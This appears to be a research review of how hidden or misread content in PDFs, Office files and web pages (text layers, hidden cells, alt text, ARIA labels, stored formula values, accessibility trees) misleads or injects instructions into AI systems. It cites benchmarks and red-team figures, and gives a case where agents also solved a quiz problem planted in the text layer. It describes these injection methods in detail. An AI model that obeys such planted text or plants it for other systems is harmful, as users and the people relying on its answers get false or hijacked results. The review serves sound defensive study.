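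By default, OpenAI's API sends page images in high detail to GPT-5.6 and later models, and in low detail to earlier ones. Sharper images may help a model notice when the visible page doesn't match the text behind it.

Developers cannot rely on the bill to reveal extra text. Google does not charge for text it extracts from a PDF for Gemini 3 models, so a page with a hidden paragraph can cost the same as a page without one. Anthropic does charge for extracted text, so a careful developer might notice an unexpectedly high token count for a nearly empty page, but a changed number or a short false answer would barely affect the count.

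All of these measurements will go out of date. By December 2026 the guides' own examples used GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, none of which Liu and Ming tested. A newer model may be better at noticing contradictions, and its maker may have replaced the extractor. A company can also change how it processes files without renaming the model, so the results may no longer hold even for the models tested. Liu and Ming reported their findings to all seven companies before submitting the paper, which gave the companies a reason to make changes. Anyone who depends on a particular product would have to test it by the route and at the document length they use.

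### Loaders for retrieval systems

Many companies use a program called a data loader to extract text from incoming PDFs and put it in a retrieval store, rather than sending the PDFs directly to a model. In *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text*, Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested five popular loaders on PDF, Word and web files. Their attacks either add text for the loader to extract (content injection) or interfere with existing text (content obfuscation). They ran 357 scenarios using 19 techniques and report that 74.4% of the attacks succeeded.

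That percentage combines three formats and two aims, so it does not give the risk for PDFs alone. It also depends on which techniques the researchers chose to include, as does Liu and Ming's count of gaps. Castagnaro and colleagues' tests of complete systems are more useful. They tested six, from pipelines whose workings they could see to commercial products such as Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. They report high success rates there too, with attacks that got past filters and changed the systems' answers.

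The choice of PDF loader affects security, though developers often choose one for its speed or price. Liu and Ming showed this by testing seven PDF loaders in LangChain, a popular framework for building applications on language models. They gave each loader a page showing a short code, with a few more characters hidden after it. Four loaders returned the code followed by all the hidden characters. One put the hidden characters before the code, one returned only some of them, and one removed them. A developer who changes the loader setting could therefore get a different code from the same page.

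These differences are consistent enough to identify the software. A four-page test file distinguished all 16 of Liu and Ming's stacks by the text they returned, and two short documents distinguished the seven LangChain loaders. An auditor or an attacker could use such files to learn how a closed service reads PDFs. In commercial products, the method reveals a type of behaviour but not the exact program, because the service may clean or divide the text afterwards.

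In a retrieval system, the search must also select the false passage before the model can read it. Liu and Ming did not measure how often that happens, and it cannot be inferred from their figures for whole documents.

### A quiz with an invisible question

Models in the split-view tests usually accepted the false text without comment. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a small test in which the models noticed something was odd but used the text anyway.

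Howard prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page. Each had five questions, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer also contained instructions for AI systems to identify themselves, supply a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*. It reversed the order of two visible questions and added a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation.

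Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both answered the five questions and the challenge on the unaltered quiz, and when given the altered quiz they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

Claude and Codex ignored most of the other additions. Neither supplied a signature, repeated the phrase or gave its model's identity on the answer sheet, and both kept the questions in their printed order. Claude explained that the sixth problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex said it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. It also acknowledged that the sixth problem was not part of the visible quiz, and then solved it.

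Howard points out that the test cannot give a failure rate, because it consists of four answer sheets, one for each model and version. Howard also did not control how either product processed the PDF. The odd requests may also have made the models more cautious. A file with the extra equation but no text addressed to an AI might have produced the same sixth answer without the explanation.

It is debatable whether the models did anything wrong. The user asked for a complete answer sheet, and a problem in the text layer could be a mistake by the teacher or something meant for a student with a screen reader. Solving it and saying where it came from is defensible, and it let the user decide. Howard objects that the user had asked for answers to the quiz, and a hidden passage had enlarged the job. That is harmless when the addition is a quadratic equation, but an extra line item in the text layer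 could also enlarge the job of an agent that pays invoices, and an explanation after the payment would come too late.

The test also exposes a limit of training models to ignore commands in documents. Both products seem to have recognised the notes to AI systems as something they should not obey. The sixth problem gave them no such signal, because it looked like all the other material they had been asked to work on. The same is true of the false paragraphs in the split-view study. (The section on incidents covers a cruder use of hidden text, in academic papers.)

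### Title, author and keywords

A PDF also has document properties, such as its title, author, subject, keywords, creation and modification dates, and the software that made it. It can store these in an older list of fields, a newer block of XMP (the structured format that image files also use), or both. As with image metadata, whoever prepares the file can write anything in the free-text fields, and someone reading the page won't see it.

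The PDF guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't cover document properties, so it is unclear from them whether these fields reach a model. Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from images, but this applies to image files, and PDFs are processed differently. Liu and Ming excluded metadata from their split-view study, so it doesn't answer the question either.

A title or keyword therefore may not reach the model when somebody attaches a PDF to a request, but developers have no written guarantee that it won't. They can partly test this by sending a PDF whose metadata title appears nowhere on its pages and asking the model for the title. A correct answer would show that the field reaches the model, but a wrong one would be weaker evidence that it doesn't, since the model might have received the title and overlooked it.

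PDF metadata can reach a model by the same indirect routes as image metadata. An agent with shell access can run a metadata reader to print a PDF's properties. A loader may also copy them into a retrieval store, where a framework such as LlamaIndex can attach them to every chunk of the document.

The PDF Association would like more systems to read the properties. Its FAQ says that many leave out some of the metadata, and argues that a title, author or list of keywords can give a model context that the pages lack and may reduce processing costs. Copyright owners can also use metadata to refuse permission for text mining. *Making the Most of Artificial Intelligence for PDF Documents* (2026), the association's July press release introducing the FAQ, urges developers to use all of the format's features.

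The Association extends this advice to the text layer. For documents made on a computer, it prefers extracted text to OCR, which is slow and can miss small or faint words. Luo and colleagues recommend the opposite for security-sensitive work. They disagree largely about whether to trust the document's author. Tables, replacement text and keywords from an honest author help a machine understand the page, and a system that reads only pictures loses this help, but a dishonest author can use the same features to mislead the machine. The FAQ acknowledges that PDFs can carry attacks on AI systems and suggests that checking digital signatures may help. A valid signature can show who signed a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether the text layer matched the page when it was signed.

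A PDF's properties can mislead other software even if no model reads them. Luo and colleagues examined how the preprint server arXiv detects PDFs made with TeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics and physics. The check relied on the file's metadata and fonts, and the researchers could defeat it completely without changing how the document looked.

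## Office documents: properties, notes, image descriptions and stored values

A PDF records where each shape goes on the page. Word, Excel and PowerPoint files mostly record content with rules for displaying it, which the application applies when it opens the file. An extractor that copies the content but skips the rules can give a model a different number from the one on the screen, or a paragraph that Word would have hidden.

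### A ZIP archive of linked parts

Office has saved files in the Office Open XML format by default since Office 2007. Each file is a ZIP archive of smaller files, called parts, written in XML, a notation that labels pieces of text. In a Word document, one part holds the body text and others hold the headers, footers, footnotes, comments, styles and properties. A workbook has a part for each worksheet, and a presentation has one for each slide. Other files in the archive record how the parts relate to one another. The specification exceeds 5,000 pages, and the programs that extract text for language models implement only some of it (Li, 2026, *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*).

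Many of these parts are carriers:

- Document properties, such as title, author, subject and keywords
- Alternative text on pictures, and the names of shapes
- Speaker notes
- Comments and tracked changes, including text that an editor deleted
- Text formatted as hidden in Word
- Hidden rows, columns and worksheets in Excel
- Hidden slides in PowerPoint, and objects lying outside the slide

Microsoft lists most of these on its support page for the Document Inspector, a tool that removes them before somebody shares a file. The page also covers less obvious places, such as email headers, printer paths and cached data. Microsoft wrote it to prevent leaks, because a recipient might unhide a worksheet that the sender meant to keep private. A dishonest sender can use the same places to get unseen text to the recipient's language model. (Office files can hold macros as well, which the section on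 embedded scripts covers.)

### What an extractor has to decide

Li divides an extractor's work into three decisions. One is selection, which determines which parts the extractor reads and which text it treats as visible. A program that reads only the body of a Word document leaves out the footer, and one that ignores the "hidden" setting includes text that Word doesn't display.

Excel stores a date or an amount as a plain number and keeps its display format elsewhere in the file. An extractor can apply that format or return the stored number.

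Converting a document to text also determines the order of that text. PowerPoint stores the position of each text box on a slide, but the specification doesn't give a reading order. A person uses the layout to decide what to read next, while an extractor needs a rule, such as following the order of the boxes in the file.

Li uses a budget as an example of interpretation. The cell for the total stores 1,000,000, but its number format shows amounts in thousands, so Excel displays $1,000. The converter MarkItDown returns 1,000,000. A manager who opens the workbook may approve a budget of $1,000, while an AI system reading the same file reports a budget of $1,000,000. The workbook contains no hidden text, and comparing the converter's output with the stored value reveals no discrepancy.

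Finance departments use this format legitimately, normally under a heading that says the figures are in thousands, so a person correctly reads $1,000 as a million dollars. But even without an attacker, an extractor that returns the heading with the stored value, $1,000,000, may lead the model to report a billion.

### Measuring ten extractors

To find out what extractors read, Li put a unique marker string in each location that could hold text, ran ten popular open-source extractors on the files, and searched the output for the markers. Li chose the locations partly by analysing the extractors' source code. Ordinary code search helped little because many libraries declare XML element names in one place and use them indirectly elsewhere. For python-pptx, a PowerPoint library, a conventional analysis found two element types that the code could read, while Li's analysis found 179.

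For 31 carriers, at least one of the ten extractors produced output that differed from what a person would see. At least one extractor returned text hidden from a person for 19 carriers, and at least one dropped text visible to a person for 12. No extractor matched the human view for every carrier.

PowerPoint extractors mostly err by returning hidden content. They returned ten of the 19 invisible carriers, and MarkItDown alone returned nine, including speaker notes, alt text, shape names, hidden slides and text outside the slide. Word extractors mostly omit visible content. They account for eight of the 12 visible carriers that went missing, and python-docx dropped six of those, among them headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Excel extractors returned hidden sheets and rows, and several also dropped sheet names and chart text.

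Extractors that selected the right text sometimes misinterpreted it or returned it in the wrong order. In the budget test, six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored value, and only Apache Tika returned $1,000. On a slide with four text boxes in two rows, only Docling read the boxes row by row, and the other four PowerPoint extractors returned them out of order. All six Word extractors joined neighbouring fragments of a word, which is correct unless Word hides one of them.

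Extractors also lose information that an author expressed through formatting. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 76 real policy documents in which somebody had marked certain requirements in red or with a highlighter. The researchers asked the model to list the marked requirements and scored its answers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many marked requirements it found with how many of its choices were right. The model scored 0.690 with the researchers' parser, which preserves colour, but 0.150 with Docling's output and 0.075 with plain text. It often guessed when it had no colour information. With Docling's output, it listed 4.3% of the unmarked requirements as marked, compared with 1.1% with the researchers' parser.

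The three researchers work at Amazon and were testing their own software, but they took the correct answers from the files' markup, and docx2python, a free library that keeps formatting, reached 0.586. Tracked changes can cause more damaging errors. Of 28 recorded revisions, plain-text extraction lost the affected value entirely in 16 and returned only the old value in three.

### Eight products in October 2026

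Li then tested whether extraction divergences mislead finished products, using five kinds of document. None contained an instruction to the model.

- A compliance report held false claims about a security certification and a vendor approval, one in hidden text and the other in alt text.
- A pump manual gave the maximum safe pressure only in the page footer.
- A spreadsheet displayed one total and stored another, as in the budget example.
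- A slide stated that a contractor indemnified a client, but common extractors reversed the two parties.
- An audit report visibly said that a data transfer was authorized, but a hidden fragment in front of the word changed it to "unauthorized" in the extracted text.

Li ran each test ten times on four chat assistants and four coding agents, for 400 trials in all. An attack counted as successful if the product adopted the false reading without mentioning any discrepancy, which happened in 64% of trials. The table gives the number of successes out of ten.

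| Test | Gemini | ChatGPT | Claude (chat) | Microsoft 365 Copilot | GitHub Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | Antigravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden claim | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Footer limit | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Number format | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Reversed clause | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered word | 10 | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
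| All trials | 100% | 40% | 80% | 80% | 86% | 82% | 24% | 22% |

Products from the same company gave very different results. The documents misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials and Claude Code in 24%. They misled Gemini in every trial, but Antigravity, Google's coding agent, in only 22%. But coding agents weren't safer in general, as the documents misled OpenAI's Codex about twice as often as ChatGPT.

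#### Why unpacking the file helped

Coding agents show the commands they run, so Li could see how each one read the file. Copilot CLI and Codex used standard extraction software and worked from the text it returned. Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the archive and inspected its parts. Those parts include the footer as well as the body, still mark hidden text as hidden, and let an agent look up a number's format. In one case, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

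Unpacking a file helps only if the agent then takes the right step. Claude Code read the footer but gave the stored total in all ten number-format trials. Antigravity usually worked out the displayed total but missed the footer every time. Antigravity did as well as Claude Code with a smaller model, which suggests that thoroughness mattered more than the model's general ability. Thoroughness also increases exposure, because an agent that opens every part of a file may read every carrier. Li's files contained no commands, so the results don't show whether an agent would obey one it found while unpacking a file.

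Li asked the chat assistants only to summarise the file, but gave the coding agents specific tasks, such as finding the total due on an invoice. A question about a total may prompt an agent to look closely at a cell that a summary would mention in passing, so the difference in requests could explain some of the gap between Claude and Claude Code.

#### The same prompt with different text

Chat assistants don't reveal the text they extract, so their wrong answers could in principle come from bad reasoning rather than bad extraction. To test this, Li gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 the extracted text directly, using the same prompt with two versions of the text. One version was MarkItDown's output from the altered document, and the other came from a clean document with the same visible content. Li left out the reversed clause because its order depends on the extractor.

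All three models gave the false reading in all ten trials of all four tests when given the altered text, and always answered correctly when given the clean text, so the difference in text caused the difference in answers. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, but the extractor had returned those at their stored values too, so their sum matched the total.

The experiment shows that the wrong text is enough to mislead a capable model that has nothing else to consult. Li instructed the models to use only the extracted text, so a model that never received the footer was right to answer that the document did not state a pressure limit. An agent with tools can reopen the file, which explains how two products using capable models can differ so much.

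Li found the same pattern in Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model. Every model Li tested began with extracted text. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on that text alone, and the attacks succeeded in every trial. Grok 4.6 also had a vision model look at the rendered document, and it resisted all five attacks. The choice of model can matter a great deal when the model determines how the file is read.

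#### How far the figures reach

Li used only a few documents for each of the five tests, partly because the chat assistants didn't allow automatic uploads. Most of the 400 trials were repetitions. For 17 of the 20 combinations of chat assistant and test, the attack succeeded either ten times or never, so the repetitions show that each product behaves consistently but reveal little about how it would handle other files. The 64% describes these documents and does not estimate the risk from Office files in general.

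Other results suggest that the documents weren't unusual. While testing a defence called Prism (described in the section on cleaning files), Li made 28 more documents that varied the wording, numbers and location of the false content. MarkItDown's output differed from what a human reader would see in all of them, and GPT-5.6, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 gave the false reading in all 84 answers. Li did not run the 28 documents through the eight products.

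### Evidence forks

In *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (August 2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues used many more documents. They looked for what they call evidence forks, which are format features that let a valid file give a person one fact and an extractor another. The team includes both researchers from the split-view PDF study. Earlier work on Office files, such as the tests of data loaders by Castagnaro and colleagues, started from a chosen set of tricks. Liu and colleagues instead had a language model go through the format's specification for features that might cause the two to see different facts.

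This produced 639 candidates, and the researchers could build test files for 542 of them. They kept a candidate only if Microsoft Office showed the true content and not the false, and at least one of 13 extraction tools returned the false content. That left 163. After removing duplicates and out-of-scope cases, they had 21 mechanisms, of which twelve were in Excel, eight in Word and one in PowerPoint.

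The main example uses a formula, which Excel stores with the result of its last calculation. When somebody opens the workbook, Excel recalculates the formula and shows 57,299. An extractor without a calculation engine returns the saved result, which in the test file is 92,874. Spreadsheets save results for good reasons, and neither number is hidden, but the model can't tell from the extracted text that 92,874 is an old saved result.

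#### Which tools returned the false content

For 14 of the 21 mechanisms, at least two-thirds of the tools that handled the format returned the false content, while at most a third did for the other seven. The difference depended on where the content was stored. Most tools read ordinary cells and paragraphs, including hidden ones, but few read attributes, link targets or alternative versions of an object.

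Changing the extractor gives little protection with Excel files, because most of the Excel mechanisms use ordinary cells, which nearly every tool reads. The choice matters more for Word. python-docx returned the false content for only one of the eight Word mechanisms, but in Li's tests it also dropped six carriers that people can see. MarkItDown has broader coverage, but it was exposed to 17 of the 21 mechanisms, more than any other tool. A company that changes extractors to recover more of its documents may also let in more false content.

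The same extractor can behave differently from one test to another. Liu and colleagues found that one version of the converter pandoc missed a text box placed off the page, while a later version returned it. Apache Tika applied the number format in Li's budget test but returned stored values in all of Liu and colleagues' number-format tests. The two studies used different formats and may have used different versions or settings.

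#### Which services repeated it

To test commercial services, Liu and colleagues built 210 documents from excerpts of real financial reports, ten for each of 21 mechanisms. They submitted each document ten times to four APIs that accept Office files, for a total of 8,400 trials. The output presented the false content as fact in 48% of trials for GLM 5.2 and 76% for Kimi K2.6, with GPT-5.5 and Qwen-doc-turbo in between. On seven web chatbots the rate ranged from 52% to 76%, and 20 of the 21 mechanisms worked on at least one service.

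As a control, the researchers sent a clean copy of each document once to every API, and none of these 840 trials produced the false content. Repetition made little difference here either. For 98.3% of the combinations of document and API, the outcome was the same all ten times. The percentages weight each mechanism equally, however rare it is in practice, so they don't estimate how often attacks succeed outside the study.

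As with PDFs, the results varied more with the ingestion path than with the model. Claude's app reads Office files with published instructions and tools that use openpyxl for Excel, pandoc for Word and MarkItDown for PowerPoint. Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 all use them, and they repeated the false content for the same 16 mechanisms. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 also matched each other when the researchers sent files by the same route. But GLM 5.2 was exposed to five more mechanisms in its web chat than through its API, although the provider gave both the same model name.

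### Two definitions of the human view

Li's count of 31 carriers includes visible text that extractors drop, while Liu and colleagues' count of 21 mechanisms covers only false content that extractors return. The studies also differ on what a person sees.

Li defines the human view as a Word document in print layout, an Excel workbook in its sheet view, or a PowerPoint presentation running as a slide show. Liu and colleagues use the default editing window in all three programs. This makes a large difference in PowerPoint. A slide show leaves out speaker notes, hidden slides and objects beside the slide, so Li counts all of them as invisible. The editing window has an area for notes, so Liu and colleagues exclude them. It also shows hidden slides in the slide list and objects beside the slide. The difference in views probably explains much of why Li found ten invisible PowerPoint carriers while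 Liu and colleagues confirmed one mechanism.

Li counts Excel page headers as visible, so an extractor that returns them is correct. Liu and colleagues count them as hidden because Excel's normal view doesn't show them, so by their standard the same extractor exposes the model to hidden text. Li's choice seems inconsistent with Li's own definition, since the sheet view normally omits page headers.

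The choice between the editing window and the slide show depends on how the organisation reviews its files. The editing window better matches what somebody sees after double-clicking an attachment, and the slide show better matches what somebody sees in a meeting. A speaker note may be obvious to the colleague who edits a presentation but unknown to the manager who approved it after watching the slides.

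### Which carriers reach a model

The table compares several carriers using Liu and colleagues' results. For each carrier, it shows how many of the tools that handled the format returned the text.

| Carrier | Format | Tools that returned it |
|---|---|---|
| Text formatted as hidden | Word | 9 of 9 |
| Hidden columns | Excel | 8 of 8 |
| Rows hidden by a filter | Excel | 7 of 8 |
| Hidden worksheets | Excel | 6 of 8 |
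| Hidden shapes | PowerPoint | 5 of 6 |
| Alt text on drawings | Word | 2 of 9 |
| Table descriptions | Word | 1 of 9 |

Only two tools, pandoc and MarkItDown, returned alt text, but it still poses a risk because Claude's app uses pandoc for Word files. All three Claude models repeated false alt text as fact. False table descriptions, which only pandoc returned, reached users of the Claude and DeepSeek web chats and of Kimi's chat and API. Li's product tests can't separate the effect of alt text from that of hidden text, because the compliance report used both.

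A false image description is especially hard to catch when the model receives no pictures, as with Word and PowerPoint files sent through OpenAI's interface. If OpenAI's extractor returned alt text, the model would have no pictures to check it against. Dropping alt text would remove false descriptions, but it would also remove the only description of the pictures that such a model could get from a legitimate file.

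Document properties do not appear in Liu and colleagues' catalogue. They may still reach a model, since the study could have missed them at several stages, but other evidence suggests that common Word extractors ignore them. Zhao and colleagues tested four of these extractors on questions from a Microsoft benchmark. All four scored zero on the 14 questions about document properties and only 0.091 out of 1 on the eleven about comments. The researchers' own parser also failed the property questions until they used the benchmark to find the omission and added the missing parts.

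Search systems are more likely to collect properties. According to Microsoft's documentation, Azure AI Search, a service that companies use to index files, extracts a Word document's properties, including its author, creation date, page count and word count. It also extracts text from embedded documents. Most of the properties leave little room for a message, but the author's name is free text. In a search system, the author field can do harm only if a developer passes it to the model, as with the metadata that LlamaIndex attaches to passages, but an agent that unpacks the archive can read the properties directly. Neither Li nor Liu and colleagues tested whether a commercial product would repeat a false document property.

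Speaker notes reach the model whenever a presentation goes through MarkItDown with the settings Li used, and often they should, because presenters may put their argument in the notes and only a few words on the slide. Microsoft's *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) deliberately includes the notes in the text it gives models for each slide, along with a layout description that indicates whether the slide is hidden and a picture of the slide as it would appear during playback. From the picture, a model can at least tell which words the audience would have seen.

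## Alt text and hidden markup on web pages

Few Word extractors return the alt text on drawings, so alt text in an Office file often never reaches the model. On a web page, whether it does depends on the form in which the agent receives the page. An agent may receive a screenshot, the source code, text extracted from that code, or the accessibility tree, a description of the page that the browser builds for screen readers. Text missing from one of these forms can appear as ordinary page content in another.

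### Four forms of a web page

Developers write web pages in HTML, which marks each piece of content as a heading, a link, an image and so on. The code can hold text that doesn't appear on the page itself:

- Alt text, which describes an image
- ARIA labels, which name buttons, menus and form fields for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people
- Comments, which developers write for one another and browsers ignore
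- Elements that the page's style rules make invisible
- The page title, which the browser shows on the tab
- The title and description inside an SVG image, a drawing stored as text (SVG files can also hold scripts, which the next section covers)

A screenshot contains almost no alt text or hidden markup, because it records only what the browser draws. It can also miss things a visitor would find by clicking. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (2025) gives the example of items in a collapsed menu. Raw HTML contains nearly all the alt text and hidden markup, but most of the code concerns appearance and wastes tokens. An extractor usually keeps the words between the HTML tags and discards the tags, along with any text stored inside them.

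The accessibility tree is a description of a web page that browsers build for screen readers. It lists the page's elements with their roles (such as "link" or "search box"), names, descriptions and states. Many agents use the tree because it is much shorter than the HTML. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) shows a form field that takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the tree. A sample tree in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) begins with the page title and gives the address of each link, so anyone who chooses a title or an address can add text that the model will read.

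The table shows what each form normally contains, though individual products differ.

| Carrier | Screenshot | Extracted text | Raw HTML | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alt text | No | Depends on the extractor | Yes | Yes |
| ARIA labels | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Comments | No | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Elements removed from view by style rules | No | Often | Yes | No |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
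| Page title | Only if the picture includes the tab | Depends on the extractor | Yes | Yes |
| SVG title and description | No | Depends on the extractor | Yes, if the drawing is part of the page's code | Usually, on the same condition |

The accessibility tree includes white text because colour makes no difference to a screen reader. It normally leaves out elements that style rules remove from view and elements that the developer marks as hidden from screen readers.

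### Six instructions on a council page

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test of extracted text. In September 2026, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that gave a subscription price of £52, the collection days, and six instructions to AI systems. Five of the instructions were hidden, one each in an HTML comment, a block hidden by style rules, white text, an image's alt text, and a one-pixel element marked as hidden from screen readers. The sixth was a visible note addressed to AI assistants.

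The instructions in the comment and the alt text never reached a model, because the extractor kept only text between tags. It didn't apply the page's style rules, so the other four instructions came through as ordinary text that looked the same as the collection days.

Saxton then asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. All three gave the correct prices and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and obeyed none of them. Saxton afterwards found no new files, tasks, sent messages or extra agents.

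This was one page on one person's home system, and Saxton doesn't say which model answered or report any repeated runs. The instructions were also easy to recognise, since a request for somebody's configuration files is out of place on a page about bins. A hidden sentence that only gave a different price might have worked better, as false statements did in the PDF tests. The alt text never reached the model, so the test can't show whether a model would have obeyed it.

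Under the rules in the table, an agent that used the accessibility tree would instead have received the white text, the visible note and the alt text, but not the comment, the styled block or the one-pixel element.

### Agents that read the accessibility tree

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, was one widely available product of this kind. OpenAI explained in its help page *Publishers and Developers* that Atlas used ARIA labels and roles to interpret pages, and advised site owners to add descriptive ones. OpenAI has since withdrawn the browser (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), but other agents read pages in the same way.

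In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) tested an agent that received the accessibility tree through BrowserGym, a research framework. They used software to search for strings that would make the agent take a chosen action, whatever the user had asked for. On copies of five real websites, the strings worked for at least 83% of 200 requests per site. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the same strings failed on two other models. The researchers also didn't measure alt text separately from other parts of the page.

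*Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test on phones, using Android's accessibility tree to attack two open-source agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use. In one of its nine attacks, an app showed harmless text on the screen and put an instruction only in the tree. The user asked for a summary of the app's content, but the instruction told the agent to open the settings and report the phone's build number. An agent has no reason to do that while summarising an app, so doing it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

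With MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 19 of 20 trials using Gemma 4 31B and 13 of 20 using Qwen3.6 35B. With Mobile-Use, it succeeded in four of five trials using Gemma and two of five using Qwen. In two more of the Qwen trials, the agent began to act on the instruction but didn't finish. Mobile-Use with Qwen was otherwise the most resistant combination, and six of the eight attacks tried on it never succeeded.

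Half the MobileRun trials also gave the model screenshots, which did not show the instruction. Overall, the hidden-text attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with screenshots and 16 of 20 without. Like the PDF services that received both page images and text, these agents often acted on text that didn't appear in the image.

The samples are small, and Deivasigamani and colleagues warn that settings pages left open in one trial may have made the next one easier. They tested two mid-sized open models on one family of phones, so the rates don't carry over to the strongest commercial models. The results do show that an agent can carry out an instruction it receives only through accessibility data.

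*RedTeamCUA* (2025) tested computer-use agents with screenshots alone, then with screenshots and the accessibility tree. Adding the tree substantially reduced the attack success rate for nearly all the agents. The researchers suggest that models recognise an injected instruction more easily as text than in a picture. But an attack that works on screenshots alone must use something visible, so the tree may help an agent resist visible instructions while also exposing it to invisible ones.

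### The Hidden-in-Plain-Text benchmark

*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (Guo and Wei, 2026) presents the largest published comparison of these carriers, a benchmark of 6,200 pages in the style of social media posts. Of these, 1,280 use alt text and 980 use ARIA labels. The rest use passages hidden by styling, text placed off the screen, or zero-width characters, which take up no space when displayed. Each page with an instruction has a matching control page.

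The benchmark tests a retrieval system, not an agent that controls a browser. By default, the model receives the five chunks that best match a question. The prompt tells the model not to follow any instructions in those chunks. An attack succeeds if the model follows one anyway, as judged by an automatic detector that the researchers checked against human ratings.

Guo and Wei then added defences. Sanitising removes hidden elements and risky attributes from the HTML, and Unicode normalisation removes zero-width characters and replaces some lookalike letters. The full set of defences also requires the model to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

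| Carrier | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden passages | 34.0 | 12.3 | 33.1 | 5.0 |
| Off-screen text | 30.1 | 9.8 | 29.3 | 4.6 |
| Alt text | 27.8 | 11.1 | 27.0 | 4.8 |
| ARIA labels | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 5.1 |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2 | 23.0 | 7.8 | 4.2 |
| Average | 24.9 | 13.1 | 21.3 | 4.7 |

Without defences, alt text was nearly as effective as hidden passages. Saxton's extractor dropped alt text, but the benchmark's software let it through, so a developer can't assume that text extraction removes it. ARIA labels succeeded much less often, and sanitising barely changed their success rate. Guo and Wei don't explain either result, though a sanitiser that leaves ARIA labels in place would explain why sanitising had so little effect.

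The researchers used about 200 more pages to test PDF text layers and the title and description fields of SVG images. The benchmark's software reads these SVG fields, but the researchers give no separate success rate for them, so it is unclear how often a model obeys an instruction in an SVG description.

The models were Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, all well behind current ones, so the differences between carriers and defences are more informative than the rates. The defences ranked in the same order on 2,350 real blog, documentation and forum pages, where sanitising reduced the attack success rate from 22.7% to 12.0% and all the defences together reduced it to 4.3%. When the researchers adapted the instructions to get past the defences, the three rates rose to 28.9%, 15.8% and 5.4%.

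### Red-team figures for browser agents

Commercial browser agents use newer models and extra safeguards, and they differ in what they read. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven of them in January and February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome based answers on hidden elements of a test page, while Brave Leo, Chrome with Gemini, Edge with Copilot, Firefox and Perplexity Comet didn't. The test can't distinguish an agent that never received the hidden text from one that received it and left it out of its answer.

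Firefox was the exception because it shows the user the prompt it sends to the model. When a user asked for a summary, the prompt contained the page's text and tab title. The site's owner chooses that title, and few people read a long one to the end, so even this restrictive design sends the model text that visitors may overlook.

Anthropic has published several results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In August 2025, it reported figures for browser-specific attacks, such as malicious content hidden in form fields. According to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, new safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to zero. The table lists this result with Anthropic's other figures for browser use, in percent.

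| Model or release | Test | Before or without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 pilot | All attacks | 23.6 | 11.2 |
| August 2025 pilot | Browser-specific attacks | 35.7 | 0 |
| Opus 4.5 | Attacker with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.8 | Combinations of known techniques | Not given | Under 0.08 |
| Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 3.7 | 0 |

The rows come from different tests, so the drop in rates from one model to the next doesn't measure progress. When Anthropic reported the 1.4%, it said that a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk. The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, which also warns that new attacks may get through. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* explains that the zero for Opus 5 depends on two separate layers of software, one that scans incoming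 content for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions.

Only the 2025 pilot has a separate rate for browser-specific attacks, and that rate combines several types. The newer figures don't show whether attacks through hidden form fields still fail every time, or how often attacks through page addresses and tab titles succeed. No known published figures from other developers cover these fields.

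Low attack success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that its browser attacks were first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. They still succeed against newer models without extra safeguards, but an attacker who worked directly on the newer models might find better attacks. In Anthropic's coding tests, the success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47% when the security firm Gray Swan trained a stronger attacking program. A better attack could similarly raise a near-zero rate against a browser agent.

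### Why deleting alt text is a poor remedy

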